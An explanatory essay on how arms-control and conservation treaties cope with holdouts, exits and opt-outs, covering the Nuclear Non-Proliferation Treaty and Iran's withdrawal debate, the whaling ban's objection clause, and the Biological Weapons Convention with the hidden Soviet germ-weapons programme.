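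Ozone monitoring is getting worse. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing. In Kigali, the parties discussed building stations in regions that have few, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on how to run them in potential host countries.

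## Can a treaty survive when a few capable states stay outside?

Every country eventually joined the ozone treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since March 1970, has about 190 members, but four of the nine nuclear-armed states are outside it. Even so, most countries that could have built a bomb have not.

### The bargain and who refused it

The treaty sorts its members into two groups. The nuclear-weapon states are the five that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (which inherited the Soviet Union's place), the United Kingdom, France and China. They promise not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its nuclear material. In return, it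 can expect help with peaceful nuclear technology. Many governments resented this arrangement from the start. Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and forty other states to take effect. This was a much easier condition to meet than the test-ban treaty's, which requires ratification by 44 named states. France and China could not block the Non-Proliferation Treaty by staying out, as both did until 1992.

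India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India objected that the treaty let China keep its nuclear weapons but barred India from having any, and Pakistan would not join without India. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that tested before 1967. None of the three had, so they could join only by giving up their weapons. South Sudan, the only other country that never joined, became independent in 2011 and has no nuclear programme.

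North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. The treaty allows a member to leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again, arguing that only one day of the original notice remained. The Security Council expressed concern but did little else. North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, and the other members have never agreed on whether it is still a party.

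### Nine nuclear powers instead of 25

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had them. Nine countries have them today: the five that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs while outside the treaty, then dismantled them and joined in 1991.

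Kennedy's warning is a poor guide to what would have happened without the NPT, because he was arguing for a test ban and describing a possibility. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty lists 44 countries with reactors. Nine of them have nuclear weapons, and the other 35, which do not, all belong to the NPT. But a country with a research reactor may be far from able to build a bomb, and many of the 35 never tried.

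CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea may be an exception, because American intelligence agencies thought it might already have made one or two bombs in the 1990s.

### How outsiders can weaken a treaty

A country that stays out can give its rivals a reason to arm. Pakistan's president, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, ordered a weapons programme in January 1972, weeks after the country lost a war to India, and India's first test in May 1974 made the programme urgent. In May 1998 India tested again, and Pakistan held its first tests 17 days later, although the United States had offered it aid to hold back. Pakistan, like India, was outside the treaty, and no member built a bomb in response.

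Outsiders can also supply members that want to cheat. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. These machines spin uranium gas to concentrate the form that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Khan took home designs and supplier lists, which Pakistan used to make material for its bomb. From the late 1980s his network sold the technology abroad. Iran bought drawings and parts, North Korea obtained centrifuges, and Libya ordered a whole enrichment plant and received a warhead design. All three were treaty members when they began dealing with Khan.

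In October 2003 Western governments diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its programme two months later. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. Libya never got a working plant, but Iran's first centrifuges copied the Pakistani design.

The Khan network probably did more damage than anything else that came from states outside the treaty. But Khan took designs from the Netherlands, and many of the people and workshops that supplied parts were in member countries, including Switzerland, Germany, Turkey and Malaysia. If Pakistan had joined the treaty, its government would have had more to lose by tolerating the trade, though those workshops would still have existed.

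A third kind of damage comes from rewarding a country that stayed out. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of the main exporters of nuclear technology, agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that put all their nuclear sites under inspection. In September 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India, which gained much of what treaty members receive for giving up nuclear weapons. India promised to open its civilian reactors to inspectors and continue its halt on testing, but it kept its weapons and its military sites stayed closed.

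Pakistan asked for the same terms and did not get them, but China kept selling it reactors. The waiver therefore weakened the suppliers' rule. There is less evidence that it harmed the treaty. No member left over the waiver, and the members agreed on a final document at the next review conference, in 2010.

A nuclear-armed outsider puts pressure on neighboring members. In 1995, Arab governments agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely only alongside a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The resolution was aimed largely at Israel, and the region still has no such zone. The IAEA's board has found six members in breach of their inspection agreements, and four of them, Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria, are in the Middle East or North Africa. Israel can't be the whole explanation, because Iraq and Iran also fought each other for eight years. Opinion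 polls have repeatedly found that about 70 percent of South Koreans want their own nuclear weapons, but their government has stayed in the treaty.

### What contained the damage

India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use and that used American heavy water. The main nuclear suppliers began meeting in London the following year and published common export rules in 1978. The group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has 48 members. France sold nuclear technology and didn't want rivals to undercut it, so it took part from the beginning, although it didn't join the NPT until 1992.

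A supplier cartel can work with far fewer members than a treaty, and it can restrict holdouts without their consent. But it covers only goods that are made in member countries and that members think to control. Pakistan bought many components one at a time, and Khan's network shipped goods through Dubai and had parts made in Malaysia, both outside the group. In 2004 the Security Council responded by requiring every country to control such exports.

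India's test also led some hesitant countries to join the treaty. The United States and Canada threatened to withhold nuclear materials and technology from countries that had not ratified. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, had secretly told Japan that the United States did not want it to ratify, because staying out would keep China unsure of Japan's intentions. After the test Kissinger reversed this position, and Japan ratified in 1976.

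Cooperation between the superpowers was probably just as important. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the United States and the Soviet Union ran something like a cartel to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons. Both had seen how disruptive a new nuclear power could be inside an alliance, so each had reason to stop its allies as well as its enemies. Each also needed the other to do the same, because a superpower that pressed its allies alone could lose them to its rival. In August 1977, for example, the Soviet Union told the United States that it had found a South African nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and pressure from several governments stopped the test.

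In Coe and Vaynman's theory, the superpowers can coerce a few holdouts only if most countries comply voluntarily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping one determined country takes 10 units of lost sales, aid and quarrels, and the superpowers will accept 60. They can then stop six countries. If only five are determined, enforcement works. If twenty are, fourteen get the bomb, and some of their neighbours will reconsider going without it. This suggests why a treaty that offers most members a tolerable bargain may still need a few powerful states to deal with the rest.

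Coe and Vaynman tested the theory against data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply, and found support for it. In Maddux (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, the historian Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight than they do to Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany and to the two evenly matched superpowers' need to stabilise Europe. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, in *A subtle call to greatness*, argue that rivalry between the superpowers gave holdouts a way to escape pressure, and that American dominance after the Cold War strengthened the effort against proliferation. Pakistan fits their argument well. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help, and Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, explained that Washington would set aside its objections to the nuclear programme "for the time being".

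When the United States could not stop friendly countries from building nuclear weapons, it pressed them to hide the weapons and not test them. Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller found that it did this with Israel, South Africa and Pakistan. Israel has never openly tested a weapon, and Pakistan did not do so until 1998. A hidden arsenal puts less public pressure on neighbouring governments to respond, though their intelligence services may know about it anyway.

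Sanctions have a poor record against countries that already have the bomb. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 and again in 1990, and Pakistan built its weapons anyway. The Security Council has sanctioned North Korea since 2006, and North Korea has tested five more times. But the countries that fear sanctions most may give up when threatened, so governments mostly end up imposing the sanctions that fail. In the mid-1970s South Korea dropped plans to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium after the United States threatened its alliance and its access to American finance.

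South Korea could also risk giving in because the United States was committed to defend it. Hal Brands, another of the reviewers in Maddux, wonders how much of this effect came from the promise and how much from the American troops stationed in the country. The distinction matters for anyone who hopes to copy the arrangement, because stationing troops is harder than making a promise.

### Did the treaty itself make a difference?

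If suppliers, superpowers and alliances kept countries from getting nuclear weapons, the treaty may have had little effect. Perhaps the countries that joined were those that didn't want the weapons anyway. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes three types of member. The first never wanted the bomb and joined for the technology and the good reputation. The second wanted the bomb but joined reluctantly under pressure, and then inspections and the risk of punishment kept it from building one. The third joined under an earlier government, and a later government regretted it but feared that leaving would reveal its plans. All three look the same in the data, because a government that wants a bomb has reason to deny it.

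Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Countries that join may already have less interest in the bomb. To try to account for this, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, estimated how likely each country was to ratify in each year from its measurable characteristics. They then compared members with non-members that had a similar likelihood of ratifying, and so should have had similar reasons to want the bomb. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65 percent a year for non-members and 1.14 percent for members.

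If these are a country's yearly chances of starting a programme, and the years are independent, a non-member has about a 50 percent chance of starting within ten years, compared with about 11 percent for a member. The result depends on the matched countries really being similar, and the matching could not use motives that governments kept secret. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question, because countries did not join the treaty at random.

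Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether the treaty restrains its members. South Africa joined only after dismantling its bombs, and Argentina and Brazil joined in the 1990s after civilian governments had ended the nuclear competition between them, so in all three countries the decision to give up the bomb came first. South Korea ratified in 1975 under American pressure while its government was still interested in a weapon, so the treaty probably restrained it. Iraq, Libya and North Korea joined and cheated. Inspectors did not discover Iraq's secret programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, which suggests that membership gave Iraq some cover for years.

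The treaty also gave suppliers and superpowers a rule to enforce, which the statistics don't capture. The United States could tell an ally to accept the same terms as everyone else, and a breach gave other governments a shared reason to act. Some of the effect of sanctions and export controls is therefore also due to the treaty, and it may not be possible to separate their effects from the treaty's.

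### The third failed conference

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet roughly every five years to review it, and they need consensus to adopt a final document. The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May without one. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites had been removed.

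The 2026 NPT Review Conference was the third in a row to fail. Russia blocked the 2022 document over references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, and the United States blocked the 2015 one over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided in 2026, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that each of the three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue and thinks review conferences should not focus on such issues.

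A failed conference has no legal effect on the treaty, and failure is common. By the usual count, members have agreed on a full final document at only four of the eleven conferences, in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010. But the last three conferences all failed, the first time there have been three failures in a row. The Arms Control Association's *Out of the Ashes* (2026) warns that the review process is becoming irrelevant.

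Superpower cooperation is also under strain. A Quincy Institute brief from January 2026 warns that an arms race between the United States, Russia and China would give many countries a reason to arm themselves, though it argues that the three still have good reasons to cooperate. Bell and colleagues (2023) argue that the sources of American influence over would-be nuclear states are all declining, so the United States will have to give up more for each agreement. In the invented example above, stopping each country would then cost more, so the same budget would stop fewer of them.

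### Iran's debate about leaving

Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reports that the United States and Iran agreed in June 2026 to end the war and reach a full settlement within 60 days, but that period ran out on 17 August. Israel and the United States have signed no final peace with Iran. By October the IAEA had reported Iran to the Security Council.

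After the attacks, Mohsen Rezaei, who heads the staff of Iran's top security council, said in August that membership in the treaty "does nothing to prevent a U.S. attack" and that a bomb would be worth more than hundreds of fighter jets. *Is Iran Planning to Withdraw From the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, published by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, quotes him. It also describes a book by Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat, which says Iran's leaders had considered leaving well before the war. Rezaei's argument is uncomfortable for the treaty's defenders because one of the attackers, Israel, has never joined, and the other, the United States, is one of the five states that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons.

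Iranian members of parliament have introduced bills to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many of them argue that staying in would "bring nothing but losses", according to John's *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026). One lawmaker, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, replied that Iran should leave only once it has a nuclear weapon, since even debating withdrawal could harm the country, according to Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026). Rezaei told Al Jazeera in September that any decision would depend on American behaviour. On 23 November the foreign ministry's spokesman said that Iran was still a member and had not decided to leave, according to Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026).

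So the threat to leave may be a bargaining move. A government that wants concessions benefits from keeping the threat open, because leaving would give up most of its leverage.

### Why an exit may do more harm than an old refusal

India's refusal to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 did not weaken the treaty, because nobody had relied on India's membership. Other governments could decide whether to join knowing that India, Pakistan and Israel were out. A member that leaves, however, removes a restraint that others were counting on and may have based their own decisions on.

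The departing country may also keep nuclear technology it acquired as a member. The treaty allows members to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes under inspection. In June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. If enriched further to about 90 percent, the level usual in weapons, this would be enough for around ten bombs. A country in this position can do much of the difficult work legally and then withdraw with three months' notice. Its exit would also end the inspections that the treaty requires, so other governments would lose information about its programme when they most needed it.

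An exit changes what the remaining members expect of each other. Kaplow (2014) argues that states judge an agreement partly by its track record, and that the record matters more when each state's restraint depends on the others'. The NPT's record already includes the refusals of India, Pakistan and Israel to join, but a second departure would be new evidence, suggesting that North Korea's was not an isolated case.

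North Korea left the treaty more than 23 years ago and no other country has followed, which is evidence against the most alarming predictions. Its neighbours Japan and South Korea are American allies that host American troops. In 2023 the United States gave South Korea a greater say in planning for nuclear war, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the treaty.

Unlike Japan and South Korea, Iran's neighbour Saudi Arabia has no treaty that commits the United States to defend it. Its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow as soon as possible. In September 2025 the kingdom signed a mutual defence pact with Pakistan, one of the three nuclear-armed states that never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

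## What happens when a treaty lets members opt out of a ban?

A state that wants to escape the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons has to leave the treaty. The 1946 whaling convention lets a government refuse a particular rule while remaining a member and keeping its vote. Four governments did this when the members voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling.

### How a member refuses a rule

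The convention created the International Whaling Commission (IWC), where each member government has one vote. Its catch limits are in an annex called the Schedule, which a three-quarters majority can change. Under Article V, in the IWC's *The Convention*, a change takes effect 90 days after the commission notifies its members, unless a government objects in that time. A single objection delays the change for everyone by at least another 90 days, so that other governments can object too. The change then binds every member except the objectors, who are exempt until they withdraw their objections. Customary law similarly exempts a persistent objector, a state that rejects a new rule from the start.

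The second window protects competitors, because whaling fleets hunted the same animals and no government wanted its own fleet to stop while a rival's carried on.

In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission set commercial catch limits at zero, starting with the 1985–86 Antarctic season and the 1986 coastal season. The vote was 25 to 7, with five abstentions. The commission promised a review by 1990, so many governments saw the ban as a pause. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024), Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983.

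### What each country did

Whaling had been shrinking for two decades. Whalers killed more than 60,000 whales a year in the early 1960s, and by 1982 the commission's quotas allowed roughly 12,000. The table counts whales caught in commercial and research whaling after the ban began, excluding subsistence hunts by indigenous communities. Each column includes the Antarctic season that ended in that year.

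| Whales killed | 1986 | 1991 | 1999 | 2006 | 2022 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2,769 | 327 | 489 | 1,221 | 270 | 293 (2025) |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 3,028 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Norway | 379 | 0 | 591 | 545 | 581 | 418 (2026) |
| Iceland | 116 | 0 | 0 | 68 | 148 | 93 (2026) |
| All four | 6,292 | 327 | 1,080 | 1,834 | 999 | 804 |

The figures up to 2022 come from the International Whaling Commission. For the latest seasons, Japan's total comes from ORCA's *Japan’s 2025 whaling season*, Norway's from ČTK's *Norští rybáři ulovili za letošní sezonu 418 plejtváků malých* (2026) and Iceland's from Iceland Review's *Iceland’s Whaling Season Ends After 93 Fin Whales* (2026).

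The Soviet Union used its objection to kill 3,028 minke whales in each of the first two Antarctic seasons of the ban, then stopped. Russia has kept the objection but not used it. Open refusal was an improvement on the period between 1948 and the 1970s, when Soviet fleets secretly killed about 180,000 more whales than they reported.

Norway stopped commercial whaling after 1987 but resumed it in 1993, which it could do because it had objected to the ban. It sets its own quotas, and its catch since resuming peaked at 736 minke whales in 2014.

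Japan also hunted under its objection for two years, killing 5,519 whales. It then withdrew the objection and turned to Article VIII of the convention, which lets each government issue permits to kill whales for research and decide how many. The meat could still be sold. Japan's first research fleet reached the Antarctic in the 1987–88 season, and by 2019 Japan had killed 17,637 whales under its research programmes.

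Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, which ruled twelve to four in March 2014 that Japan's Antarctic whaling programme was not for scientific research. The judges accepted that some of the work was science but found the number of whales unreasonable for the programme's stated aims. Norway announced the next day that it would keep its quota of 1,286 whales, according to The Nordic Page's *Norway Keeps Whaling Quota, Environmentalists React* (2014). Japan skipped one Antarctic season and returned with a new research programme. In October 2015 it told the United Nations that it would no longer accept the court's jurisdiction over disputes about living marine resources.

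Japan gave notice in December 2018 and left the International Whaling Commission on 30 June 2019. The Fisheries Agency of Japan says that the review of the commercial whaling ban due by 1990 had never produced a result, and that ending the ban needs a three-quarters majority, which Japan saw no prospect of getting. Japan resumed commercial whaling in its own waters that July and stopped hunting in the Antarctic. Its catch fell from 639 whales in 2018 to 307 in 2020.

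Iceland did not object in 1982, after its parliament decided by a single vote to accept the ban. It hunted under research permits until 1989 and left the commission in 1992. In 2002 it rejoined with a reservation to the ban. The commission accepted the reservation by one vote, and several members still dispute it. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006. It had missed the deadline for objecting, but it got much the same exemption by leaving and rejoining.

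### The American threats

Two American laws put pressure on whaling countries. The Pelly Amendment of 1971 lets the president ban imports of fish from a country whose citizens undermine an international fishery conservation programme. In 1992 Congress extended it to other goods. Under the Packwood–Magnuson Amendment of 1979, if the Secretary of Commerce certified that a country was undermining the whaling convention, the government had to cut that country's fishing allocation in American waters by at least half.

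An objection did not protect a country from either law. Norway, for example, could hunt whales lawfully under the convention and still be certified. The laws also covered countries outside the treaty. After the United States certified Chile, Peru and South Korea in 1978, all three joined the commission.

The fishing threat worked best against Japan, whose boats caught hundreds of thousands of tonnes of fish a year in American waters, a catch worth far more than its whales. In 1984 the two governments agreed that Japan would end commercial whaling by 1988 and the United States would not certify it. Conservation groups sued, arguing that the law did not allow such a deal, but the Supreme Court upheld it by five votes to four in 1986. Statista also says Japan withdrew its objection because of the threat to its fishing access.

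The United States certified the Soviet Union in 1985 and halved its fishing allocation, and Soviet commercial whaling ended two years later. In July 1986, a month after the United States certified Norway, Norway announced that it would suspend commercial whaling after the 1987 season.

The leverage faded as the United States gave its fishing grounds to American boats, and by 1988 Japan had almost no fishing rights there left to lose. That year the United States certified Japan over its research whaling and withheld the rest, but Japan continued whaling. President Clinton declined to ban imports after Norway resumed whaling in 1993. The United States certified Iceland three times between 2004 and 2014, but Iceland lost no trade. No president has banned imports over whaling.

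The threat to take away foreigners' fishing rights was credible because doing so helped American fishermen. An import ban, by contrast, would have raised prices for American shoppers and might have broken trade rules. The laws therefore worked for about ten years, while the United States still had fishing rights to withhold.

### Did the right to object empty the ban?

The Environmental Investigation Agency (2024) counts more than 44,000 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland between 1986 and August 2024. About half were killed under objections to the whaling ban. Norway killed about 15,400 whales under its objection between 1993 and 2022. Japan killed more than that under research permits after it withdrew its objection. Even if the convention had allowed no objections, members could still have killed whales under its research clause.

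The right to object may also have helped the ban to pass, because a government that could lose the vote without being bound by the result had less reason to fight it. The 25 votes in favour were 78 percent of the 32 cast. If two of the five abstaining governments had voted against, the share would have been 74 percent and the proposal would have failed. Nobody can know how the abstainers would have voted under a stricter treaty.

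If the whaling convention had not let members object to the ban, Japan and Norway would probably have left in the 1980s. They could have done so with about six months' notice, and the convention has no trade penalty for leaving. The commission would have lost their scientists, their catch reports and any chance to argue with them. Under the ozone treaty, a two-thirds vote binds all members to faster cuts, but the treaty's trade ban makes leaving expensive.

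Their departure might not have led to many more whale deaths, though. Iceland caught no whales during its ten years outside the commission, and Japan's catch halved after it left. Japan still calculates its catch limits with a method the commission developed. The limits published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs total 437 whales a year, or 0.6 percent of the estimated 72,000 in the areas where Japan hunts.

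The total damage from whaling is also the sum of what each country does. Killing a few hundred whales from large populations adds little to that total, so the other members could tolerate Norway's objection. They could not have done so if a single catcher boat could wipe out a species. If one country alone could cause the harm a ban was meant to prevent, letting members opt out would remove most of the ban's benefit.

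An opt-out keeps an industry going. Norway and Japan still have whaling boats, crews and politicians who defend them, and Japan's whaling company launched a new factory ship in 2024. These make it easier to return to larger catches if demand ever recovers.

### Falling demand

Japan produced more than 200,000 tonnes of whale meat a year in the early 1960s. In 2025 it produced about 1,530 tonnes, according to ORCA, against an industry target of 2,000. The government spends about 5 billion yen a year to support whaling, including surveys and campaigns to get people to eat whale, according to a Fisheries Agency budget request. That is roughly 17 million yen for each whale caught.

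Norway is the clearest test because the ban doesn't bind it. Its whalers were allowed to take 1,641 minke whales in 2026 and took 418, about a quarter. Hvalur, the only company still whaling in Iceland, left its 2024 and 2025 quotas unused because it had too few buyers (Hivert, 2026, *The return of whale hunting in Iceland stirs public debate*). Bad weather kept its boats in port for 25 days of the 2026 season. Its 2026 quota was 150 whales, but 34 of them had to come from waters too far east to be practical, which left 116 (Skessuhorn, 2026, *Hvalveiðum sumarsins er lokið*).

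But the drop in the 1980s was too sudden for falling demand to explain. Japan killed 2,750 whales in 1987, counting the Antarctic season that ended that year, and 273 in 1988. The ban and the American threat caused the drop together, because the ban had no penalty of its own and the United States needed an international rule to enforce.

The ban probably also weakened demand. Japanese households had less whale to buy for decades and got used to other meat. A separate treaty on endangered species prohibits commercial trade in several whale species, so Norwegian whalers can export to very few countries. Japan, Norway and Iceland opted out of parts of that treaty too. The whaling ban's effect was largest in the first few years, and since then weak demand has probably done more to keep catches low.

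### A pause that became permanent

The commission's 2026 meeting in Hobart, Australia, marked forty years of the ban. Antigua and Barbuda and four co-sponsors proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling. Its supporters dropped it on the last day, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026). A proposal for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic also failed, as it had at earlier meetings.

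The voting rule helps explain both results. Ending the ban and creating a sanctuary each require a three-quarters majority, so if all 89 members vote, 23 can block either. The 1982 text set the catch limit at zero until the commission agreed on another one, so the ban would continue if the promised review ended without agreement. If the zero limit had instead expired in 1990 unless members renewed it, whaling countries would have needed only about a quarter of the votes to bring commercial whaling back.

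Iceland's government plans to submit a bill in February 2027 that could ban whaling permanently, according to *Iceland's Last Whaling Company Shrugs Off Threat Of Permanent Ban* (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2026). In a June poll, 41 percent of Icelanders opposed whaling and a third supported it. Kristján Loftsson, chief executive of the whaling company Hvalur, expects it to survive because earlier bills failed.

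## Does a near-universal ban hold when no one can check it?

Norway can hunt whales openly because it objected to the whaling ban in time. The Biological Weapons Convention doesn't let members opt out by objecting, so a member that wants germ weapons must either leave, on three months' notice, or cheat. The Soviet Union cheated from the day the treaty took effect until the country broke up.

### A ban without inspectors

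The ban covers germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or peaceful purposes, along with the bombs and sprayers designed to spread them. Under this rule, known as the general purpose criterion, a laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), from a series of daily reports on the treaty's meetings, explains that the criterion extends the ban to germs nobody has discovered yet. The criterion also makes cheating hard to prove, because the same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb.

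The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, and France and China joined in 1984. It had 165 members by the end of 2011 and reached 189 in 2025, when Comoros and Kiribati joined, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). Eight countries remain outside. Four signed but never ratified, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel never signed. Israel is probably the most capable of the eight.

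No inspectors enforce the ban. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. Only Russia has complained to the council under the treaty. In 2022 it accused the United States and Ukraine of running weapons laboratories, and the council voted down its request for an inquiry. Members also promise to file yearly forms about their high-security laboratories and defence research, but nobody checks the forms. By early December 2025, 117 members had filed that year's form, a record for the sixth year running (CBW Events, 2025), but 72 had not. The treaty's permanent office has four staff.

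### The Soviet programme

In the early 1970s, soon after signing the treaty, the Soviet leadership approved a secret programme to apply the new genetic science to weapons. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made vaccines and medicines. The programme grew after the treaty took effect. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in the memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that about 60,000 people worked on it at its height in the 1980s. He also wrote that a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax within ten months of an order. Historians doubt some of Alibek's details, but *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, draws on many other witnesses and also describes an enormous effort.

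In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly questioned this explanation in 1980, but some American scientists found it plausible, and the argument lasted more than a decade.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, finally took a team to the city in 1992. Meselson and colleagues (1994) reported in *Science* that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from the laboratory. Farm animals had died along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before people fell ill. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, which limited the deaths, but the same programme also worked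 on smallpox, which is contagious.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described research on plague. The American and British governments protested privately to Moscow. Their experts visited several sites in January 1991, but their hosts denied everything. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992. In May that year Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Russia also declared to the other members that it had run an offensive programme until March 1992.

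Yeltsin ordered Russia's biological weapons work to stop, but foreign inspectors have never been inside the country's main military laboratories. Since 2021 the US State Department has concluded that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

### Why membership did not stop it

By 1984 every country that openly had nuclear weapons belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, and so did India, which had tested a nuclear device. Yet the Soviet germ weapons programme was near its peak. Joining had barely constrained the Soviet Union, because a promise restrains a government only if breaking it is likely to bring some loss. Suppose a government gains 10 by cheating and loses 50 if it is exposed. On average, it benefits from cheating whenever the chance of exposure is below one in five.

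The Soviet government had reason to think that it was unlikely to be caught and that the consequences would be minor if it were. It maintained its false explanation of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak for 13 years, despite 66 deaths and American satellite surveillance. When Pasechnik exposed the programme, the British and American governments kept quiet, partly to avoid weakening Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, during talks on other weapons. The Soviet Union would have vetoed any action on a complaint to the Security Council.

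The treaty may have made the secret Soviet programme more attractive, because the United States had given up its biological weapons after President Nixon renounced them in 1969. Alibek recalled that many Soviet officials did not believe the Americans had done so and assumed they were cheating too. Inspectors might have reassured these officials that the Americans were complying, as well as deterring Soviet cheating.

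Secret cheating also makes other governments underestimate the danger. In the earlier example of weakest-link harm, one holdout with a 2 percent annual risk and five parties with 0.2 percent each produced a 26 percent chance of disaster in ten years. If one of the five secretly has the same 2 percent risk as the holdout, the true chance is 38 percent.

### Iraq

Iraq signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, under the terms that ended the Gulf War. By then it had made thousands of litres of anthrax and botulinum toxin and filled 25 missile warheads and more than 150 bombs with biological agents.

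The ceasefire gave UN inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq, but they still needed four years to establish what it had done to develop biological weapons. Iraq denied having had an offensive programme. The inspectors found that it had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. Iraq admitted making the agents in July 1995, but admitted putting them into weapons only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected that August. The inspectors destroyed the main plant in 1996.

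Inspectors can find a hidden biological programme, as they did in Iraq. But Iraq accepted their powers only after losing a war, with sanctions in place until it cooperated. No government has voluntarily offered such access.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

Members began negotiating a protocol to check compliance in 1995. By 2001 Tibor Tóth, who chaired the talks, had produced a 218-page compromise draft. Each country would declare its most relevant laboratories and factories, and a new organisation would visit some of them at random. The organisation could also request visits to clear up doubts about a declaration and investigate suspected breaches, including unusual outbreaks of disease. More than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks supported the draft as the basis for a final deal. On 25 July the United States said it could not accept the text "even with changes".

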